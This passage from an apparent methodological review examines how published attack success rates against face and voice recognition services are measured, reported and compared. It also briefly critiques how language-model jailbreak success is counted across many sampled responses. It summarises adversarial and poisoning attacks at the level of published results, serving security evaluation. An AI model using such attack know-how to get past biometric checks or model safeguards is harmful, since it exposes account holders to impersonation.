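The system's answers help an attacker most when attacks built on the surrogate transfer poorly. Kim and colleagues tested their 2025 method on two collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild and FairFace, the second of which has many more people who are not white. When the chosen attribute was male, the transfer version succeeded on Amazon's service 47.96% of the time on the first collection and 0.01% on the second. With score queries, the rates were 91.45% and 93.87%. The researchers attribute the drop in the transfer version's success rate to training data that consist mostly of white faces,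 which makes different networks' outputs agree poorly on other faces.

An ordinary attack by Kim and colleagues showed the same weakness. It used projected gradient descent with a large perturbation budget to make untargeted changes to photographs. On the researchers' own network, it succeeded 99.8% of the time for both Labeled Faces in the Wild and FairFace. When they tested the altered photographs on another network, the success rate fell to 87.6% for Labeled Faces in the Wild and 5.3% for FairFace.

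### Hiding the scores

If a system returns only decisions, the 100 chosen faces are almost useless to the attacker. With an FMR of 0.001 and independent comparisons, there is a 90% chance that the system rejects all of them, in which case he learns only that the victim does not closely resemble any of 100 strangers. His success rate is then roughly the transfer rate, which was between 22% and 63% at the default threshold in the Amazon tests.

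Hiding scores does not make the system safe from a patient attacker. Hwang and colleagues list a voice attack called Occam that uses only decisions, though it needs about 10,000 queries and a recording of the victim. Hiding scores can therefore reduce the success rate sharply at a budget of 100 queries but much less at 10,000, and a study that reports only one budget would not show the difference.

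Kim and colleagues warn that returning only decisions may conflict with European rules on AI and data protection, because operators usually meet the right to an explanation by providing confidence scores. This argument supports explaining a decision to the person concerned, but less clearly supports returning an exact score for every query.

Adding random noise to the scores is a compromise, but it may make the system less accurate. If the noise changes with every query, the attacker can submit the same sample repeatedly and average the results. Halving the remaining noise takes four times as many queries, so the defence mainly slows the attack. In the tests on FAKEBOB, a defence that smoothed the audio similarly made the attack take more effort but did not prevent it from succeeding.

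Kim and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold on an existing network makes the system reject too many rightful users, so they trained a prototype for the stricter setting from the start. The attack's success rate fell by more than 80% with the same number of queries. Later results in *Breaking High Confidence* show why such figures need retesting as attacks improve.

### Limiting attempts

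A limit on attempts cuts off the curve of success against queries. If an account locks permanently after five failures, the relevant figure is ASR(5), and none of the attacks described here could collect the answers it needs. A daily limit only slows the attacker down. At five queries a day against one account, the published query counts would take this long:

| Attack | Queries per victim | Time at five a day |
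|---|---|---|
| FAKEBOB on Talentedsoft | 2,500 | 500 days |
| Hwang and colleagues, adaptive, strict threshold | 800 | 160 days |
| Face attacks with fixed queries | 100 | 20 days |
| Hwang and colleagues, fixed queries | 50 | 10 days |

A daily limit that would have stopped most attackers in 2019 might now delay them by less than two weeks. The 2025 face attack also needs one-off preparatory comparisons, but these do not involve the victim's account, so a limit on that account would not affect them.

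### Monitoring the queries

Adaptive attacks often submit long series of closely related samples, and *Breaking High Confidence* cites research showing that providers can detect such patterns and refuse the requests. Fixed queries are harder to detect this way because the samples are unrelated and do not depend on earlier answers. However, a provider could still notice dozens of strangers' faces or voices in a row failing to match the same account.

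Monitoring also makes some queries riskier for the attacker than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which concerns general image classifiers, criticises decision-based attacks for treating all queries as equal. It cites an attack designed to avoid risky queries, which made about ten million queries in total for every thousand risky ones. If rejections alert a biometric system, a study should report both the number of rejections its attack causes and the total number of queries. An attack with few rejections might escape a lockout but exceed a limit on total traffic.

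An operator can monitor only the queries that reach its own system. Kim and colleagues used scores from Amazon's service to generate faces from photographs of themselves, then registered those faces as profile pictures on Bumble and Badoo, dating apps publicly known to use Amazon's face recognition. The profiles passed the apps' live face checks when the researchers themselves appeared on camera. Because the queries had gone to Amazon, limiting attempts within the apps could not have stopped them.

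## When can two attack success rates be compared?

We can't conclude from success rates alone that an attack that works 99% of the time is stronger than one that works 60% of the time, or that a system that admits 5% of attacks is safer than one that admits 20%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for such conclusions. The two rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must measure it accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

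In one published comparison of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse, one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method's score in effect counted a request as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, whereas the second method got only one response per request. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is about 98%.

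Accurate measurement is harder for language models than for biometrics, because someone or something has to judge whether each response is harmful. If the true success rate is *α*, a judge who recognises a share TPR of the real successes and mistakes a share FPR of the failures for successes will report, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model but makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

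A biometric system's own decision usually determines whether an attack worked. In the 2025 study of generated faces by Kim and colleagues, however, success also depended on the chosen attribute. The attribute was assessed by one classifier for the open-source systems and by the vendors' software for the commercial ones, so part of any difference between the two groups could come from the assessment methods. But most of the problems in biometrics concern the other condition, that the rates estimate the same thing.

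### Samples the system refuses

In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues prepared 200 altered voices on a surrogate model and submitted them to Microsoft's Azure authentication service. The service returned the error "too noisy" for 190 of them and accepted one of the other 10. The published success rate is 10% because it excludes the 190 errors. Counting all 200 submitted voices, the rate is 0.5%.

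The 10% estimates how often the voice comparison fails once a sample reaches it, and the 0.5% estimates how often this attacker gets in. Chen and colleagues suspect that Azure checks the noise level before it compares voices. The noise had about 13% of the speech's power in the refused samples and 7% in the others. A quieter attack might get more samples past the check, but ten voices are too few to infer its success rate.

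A different selection affects their result for open-set identification on Azure. When they submitted 100 altered voices as files, the service identified 26 as the target. They then played only the successful voices through a loudspeaker and reported a success rate of 70%, so the higher rate does not show that the loudspeaker helped. If the other 74 would have failed, the rate for the whole set was about 18%.

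Readers can calculate whichever rate they need if a study reports the numbers of samples prepared, submitted, processed and accepted. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) contains the rules that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, uses to certify biometric products. If a system cannot capture a usable sample from an impostor's mask or recording, these rules count the transaction as a failed attack. The FIDO Alliance keeps such transactions in the denominator because some systems respond to a detected attack by not capturing a usable sample.

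### Errors made without an attack

Some studies calculate attack success as 1 minus the system's accuracy under attack. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, treat the two measures as two ways of reporting the same information. That holds only if the system makes no errors on unaltered samples. One of their image classifiers correctly classified about 79% of unaltered pictures, so by this calculation an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 21%.

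Consider a closed-set system that correctly names 90 of 100 enrolled people. An attack makes it misname 18 of those 90, and it still misnames the other 10. One minus accuracy is then 28%, but the attack succeeded on only 18 of the 90 people the system had named correctly, or 20%. Applying the earlier correction for unaltered samples to the 28% also gives 20%.

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tests whether radio interference with a camera disrupts face matching. It avoids this error by comparing each person's false non-match rate with and without the attack. However, it counts the attack as successful for a person if the rate rises at all, so a rise from 10% to 11% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Two short videos of the same person rarely give the same error rate, so even useless interference could appear to succeed against up to about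 half the participants. Comparing two undisturbed videos of each person would show how many such rises occur by chance. The study also reports the false non-match rates at FMRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which are easier to compare with other results.

### Thresholds set for different error rates

A success rate means little without the FMR at which the tester set the threshold. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim and colleagues ran an earlier attack against Amazon's face comparison service. The attack had some success at moderate thresholds, but its success rate never exceeded 0.60% at the strict threshold, a similarity of 99 on the service's 0-to-100 scale. Testing at only one of these thresholds could have made the attack look like either a threat or a failure.

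Thresholds can also vary within a study. The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues used the most accurate threshold for each of three photo collections, but a fixed threshold for FairFace. A difference between collections in the open-source tests may therefore reflect the threshold as well as the faces.

Two attack success rates can be compared when both testers set the threshold for the same false match rate (FMR), measured on the kind of image the attack uses, with the same face detection and cropping. Using the same similarity score as the threshold is not enough, because a score of 0.30 between strangers may be rare on one network and common on another.

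Parlayıcı and colleagues also report differences in cosine similarity, which need no threshold. For one set of results they gave only these differences, because a different set of thresholds would have changed the success rates by 1 to 3 percentage points. Differences in similarity are useful for comparing attacks on one network, but they don't show how often an attack succeeds. A change of 0.1 may also matter much more on one network than on another.

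### Attempts, accounts and accomplices

Imagine an attacker who tries five altered faces against each of four accounts. All five open Ana's account, one opens Ben's, and none opens Carla's or David's. The same 20 results support four different rates:

| What the study counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Accounts opened at least once | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Attackers who opened at least one account | 1 of 1 | 100% |
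| Attackers who opened every account | 0 of 1 | 0% |

If an attack counts as successful when any one of its tries succeeds, its success rate rises with the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that changing the evaluation settings can reverse a ranking. One jailbreak led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when each was allowed at most five responses per request. They also changed how the first jailbreak searched for a response, which may explain part of the reversal.

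The baseline should allow as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a language model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, with a similar number of tries but a different judge. In biometrics, an attack that may submit 50 different faces should be compared with 50 different unaltered faces. At an FMR of 1%, the unaltered faces would produce at least one match about 39% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

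The FIDO Alliance measures success rates per transaction, and each transaction may include several attempts. For remote face checks, such as comparing a selfie with a passport, a product must limit users to five transactions, but laboratories normally test with the limit switched off. If attacks succeed in 7% of transactions, an attacker allowed five has up to about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once if the results are independent, but only a 7% chance if a mask that fails once always fails.

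Requiring every attempt to succeed has the opposite effect. Wu, Cheng and colleagues, in *UniID*, describe an insider who wears a printed patch on his face while enrolling in a door-access system. The patch shifts his stored reference towards the faces of his accomplices, who can later get in as him without any disguise. The attack succeeds only if every accomplice matches that reference. Averaged over six networks and two photo collections, the white-box rates were as follows:

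| Accomplices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them get in | 99.1% | 87.1% | 69.4% | 38.8% | 11.3% |

The joint success rate of 11.3% is what ten accomplices would achieve if each got in about 80% of the time independently. But one patch has to serve all ten, so their results are not independent, and the joint rate doesn't give the individual rate. Wu and colleagues would need to report that separately.

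The number of people is also easy to misread. The paper's summary gives a top black-box rate of 79% for "3-user scenarios", meaning the insider and two accomplices. The average over three research networks was 70.7% with two accomplices and 33.7% with three. Because the attack alters the enrolled data, it is poisoning in the terms used earlier, and its rates should not be averaged with those for evasion.

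Its results also illustrate the threshold problem. With three accomplices and photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against ArcFace-18 and 57% against ArcFace-50. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to the weaker network's simpler design and smaller training set. But they used a similarity threshold of 0.24 for both networks, which may have different FMRs at that threshold.

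### Unequal perturbation budgets

Patch size affected the results of *UniID* as much as the number of accomplices did. With three accomplices, the success rate against MagFace-18 was 6% for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, 60% for 15 by 15 and 97% for 25 by 25. The largest patch covers only about 5% of the face.

The same problem affects voices. When Chen and colleagues doubled the permitted change to the waveform in their Azure identification test, the success rate rose from 26% to 34%, and the noise rose from about a fifth of the speech's power to three fifths. If two identical systems were tested, one at each limit, the one tested at the higher limit would look weaker.

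If two studies limit the same kind of change and both plot success against budget, their success rates can be compared at any budget both have tested. No simple conversion exists between different kinds of limit, such as the area of a patch and the largest change to any pixel. When the limits differ in kind, the fairest test is to run both attacks on the same system with the same people, within limits set by how the system is used, such as what a guard would overlook.

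Giving attacks the same numerical limit on how much they can change an image is not always fair. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared their attack, AdvColor, with four others. AdvColor tints the whole picture, which changes every pixel a lot but leaves the face recognisable. The other attacks were designed for small changes but were given equally large limits. The images they produced were often so distorted that the system could no longer match the face. Letting each attack use its own best setting below a shared maximum would avoid this problem.

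### Image files and cameras

Attacks usually succeed less often when they must pass through a camera or microphone, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested printed stickers and printed spectacle frames for impersonation. The stickers' success rate fell by half on average from digital to physical tests. The frames worked digitally but failed physically, so a digital test alone would have greatly overstated their threat.

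A physical test can also give a higher rate than a simulation if other conditions differ. With two accomplices, *UniID* succeeded 27% of the time against the commercial system ArcSoft in simulation and 47% with a printed patch. The physical test used a patch of a different shape and 20 volunteers instead of celebrity photographs. In a separate test, the success rate was above 80% in ordinary indoor light but fell to about 10% in light twice as bright.

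The equipment affects unaltered samples as well. Chen and colleagues played altered voices from one metre away to the older of their two main systems, GMM, and the attack succeeded every time in authentication. Under the same conditions, the system rejected 62% of rightful users' recordings, so the 100% success rate is not evidence about a system that works normally. With the ivector system, the attack succeeded less often at longer distances partly because sound quality fell for all recordings. At eight metres the attack worked 10% of the time, but the system also rejected 32% of genuine recordings, compared with none at one metre.

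Changing only the phone that recorded the sound lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 80%. A report of a physical attack therefore needs to describe the equipment, distance and surroundings, and give the success rate of unaltered samples recorded in the same way.

### The comparison and the rest of the system

Many success rates describe one component. Cao and colleagues attacked a face system in three stages: a spoof detector, a check of image quality, and the comparison with enrolled people. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim, so the comparison needs no deceiving as long as the face stays recognisable, and the main obstacle is the spoof detector. Several digital attacks fooled the detector every time, but the paper's overall rates for them differ widely:

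| Attack | Spoof detector fooled | "Overall" success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas | 100% | 1% |
| SignOpt | 100% | 12% |
| RayS | 100% | 47% |
| AdvColor, aimed only at the detector | 100% | 72% |
| AdvColor, also preserving image quality | 100% | 97% |

For attacks tested with two kinds of limit, the table gives the L2 version, except that Ilyas used a limit on the largest change. All five would have ranked equally in an evaluation of the detector alone.

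Even the "overall" rate may leave out failures. The paper defines it as the share of images matched to the right person among those that had already passed the detector and the quality check. The probability of passing all three stages is

$$P(\text{detector})\times P(\text{quality}\mid\text{detector})\times P(\text{match}\mid\text{both})$$

and the definition covers only the last factor. For AdvColor's physical version, the paper gives a rate of just over 96% against the detector and 88% overall. If the 88% follows the definition, only about 85% of the images would pass both the detector and the comparison, and fewer still if the quality check rejected any. Counting every image submitted would settle the matter.

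Adding a detector can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Lorenz and colleagues multiply an attack's success rate by the share of altered images that a detector misses. On one dataset of small images, this lowered the rate for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 100% to at most 7%, depending on the detector. The rate for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest alteration that works, fell from 100% to between 46% and 55%. But the detectors were little better than chance on DeepFool's images, and a detector that performs at chance also rejects many genuine users. A success rate measured with a detector should therefore be reported with the detector's false alarm rate.

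### Who attacks whom

The success rate of an impersonation attack depends on who the attacker and the target are. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) used photographs of 2,622 celebrities and measured how many of them each attacker could pass as with a given amount of alteration. One attacker could impersonate 6.5% of the others and another 17.7%. A study that happened to choose the second attacker would report almost three times the success rate of one that chose the first.

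*Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) exploits such differences, which biometrics researchers call the "biometric menagerie", by creating voices meant to match as many enrolled people as possible. The success rate differed markedly between men and women, and the attack carried over to other populations but not necessarily to the other sex. An average over both sexes could therefore misstate the success rate for each.

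Which kind of attacker a success rate describes depends on how the study pairs attackers with targets. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) tests an attack that projects a computed pattern onto the attacker's face. In one test, all 25 participants tried to pass as the same celebrity. In another, participants tried to pass as the five people in a database who most resembled them. The second test represents a criminal who can choose a victim who looks similar, while random pairs represent one who needs a particular person's account.

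*UniID* shows how large this effect might be. With ten randomly chosen candidates, only 22.2% of possible pairs could both be accepted as the insider on ArcFace-18. When Wu and colleagues selected accomplices whose features were close to the insider's and to one another's, two accomplices succeeded in 100% of tests on the same network. They had also improved the patch and tested 100 insiders instead of one, so we don't know how much of the gain came from selection.

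### What an average hides

Suppose an attack succeeds against 5% of a bank's 100 customers on average. Perhaps it always works on five of them and never on the rest, or perhaps it works one time in twenty on everyone. These are different risks:

| | Five customers always vulnerable | Everyone equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| One try on a random customer | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent tries on a random customer | 5% | 40% |
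| One try on the most vulnerable customer | 100% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect in language models. At most randomness settings, the average success rate for one response stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness, because more requests acquired a small chance of working. A biometric study can show which case applies by publishing the success rate for each victim, or at least the highest rates and the share of people never impersonated.

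FIDO Alliance's rules limit the success rate for each type of attack instrument, so a low average can't hide a type that often succeeds. Each laboratory test covers 14 types, such as fingers cast from different materials. For each type, the laboratory copies the biometrics of 15 people and tries each copy ten times, for a total of 150 transactions. The success rate for each type must not exceed 15% or 7%, depending on the certificate. For remote face checks, the limit is 7% for each type and 4% for all types together.

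The separate limits catch a single type that always works, which a pooled rate could hide. Weakness spread more evenly across types can still exceed the overall limit. If every type succeeded 10 times in 150, a remote face check would pass each separate limit of 7% but fail the overall limit of 4%.

These limits give much less protection to a person who is easy to imitate. If one of the 15 participants could be imitated every time and the others never, each type of attack would succeed 10 times in 150, or 6.7%. A phone's fingerprint reader could then pass at the 7% level even though all 14 types always worked on one participant. A remote face check would fail in this case, because its overall limit is 84 successes in 2,100 attempts and this person alone would account for 140. If only half the types worked on that person, the total would be 70 and the face check would pass.

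### How precise is the rate?

A small test leaves a wide range of possible rates. For *n* independent attempts with an observed success rate *p*, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Azure authentication, processed voices: 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
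| Azure authentication, submitted voices: 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| Light projection, FaceNet: 23 of 25 | 92% | 75% to 98% |
| Light projection, SphereFace: 21 of 25 | 84% | 65% to 94% |
| Light projection, commercial system: 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| An attack that works 99 times in 100 | 99% | 95% to 99.8% |

In the light-projection results, FaceNet was fooled by two more of the 25 people than SphereFace was. That difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that FaceNet is weaker. When the same people attack both systems, the most informative figures are how many succeeded only on the first and how many only on the second.

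These intervals are too narrow when a study tests the same people repeatedly. The 200 voices sent to Azure imitated two speakers. The sticker study ran 3,300 physical impersonation tests, but with three victims and apparently ten attackers. If the attack always worked on two of the victims and never on the third, 2,200 of the 3,300 tests would succeed. Treating the tests as independent gives an interval of 65% to 68%. But the result is closer to two successes in three trials as evidence about other victims, which gives an interval of 21% to 94%.

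If each person takes part in *m* tests and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same person, *N* tests contain roughly as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With FIDO Alliance's 150 transactions, ten per person, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 27. An observed rate of 10 in 150 then has an interval of about 2% to 22%, instead of 4% to 12%. The product would still pass the 7% limit, which applies to the observed rate.

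FIDO Alliance is more careful with errors that occur without an attack. Its laboratories draw people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and then draw from each chosen person's transactions. They calculate the error rate and repeat the process at least 1,000 times. The spread of the results reflects differences between people as well as between tests. The upper end of an 80% interval must meet the limit. Attack studies could use the same method, drawing attackers and victims separately.

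Such an interval doesn't account for variation in how researchers prepare the attack. *UniID* includes three tests of ten accomplices on MagFace-18, with the same photo collection, patch size and position, and the success rates are 12%, 18% and 28%. If each test covered 100 insiders, as the main test did, random choice of insiders is unlikely to explain the whole range. Researchers could measure the variation by preparing the attack from scratch several times.

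### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes an attack success rate should state:

- the task, the attacker's goal and the exact condition for success;
- how many samples the attacker prepared and submitted, how many the system refused, and how many succeeded;
- how often unaltered samples succeeded under the same conditions;
- the threshold, with the FMR and FNMR measured on similar samples, and for identification also the gallery size and the rule for returning candidates;
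- what the attacker knew, including which surrogates and which pictures or recordings of the victim he had;
- the limits on alterations, tries and queries, and whether one success was enough;
- how the researchers chose attackers and victims, how many different people took part, and how the results varied between them;
- whether the samples passed through a real sensor, and which spoof detectors and quality checks were active;
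- a confidence interval that allows for repeated tests on the same people.
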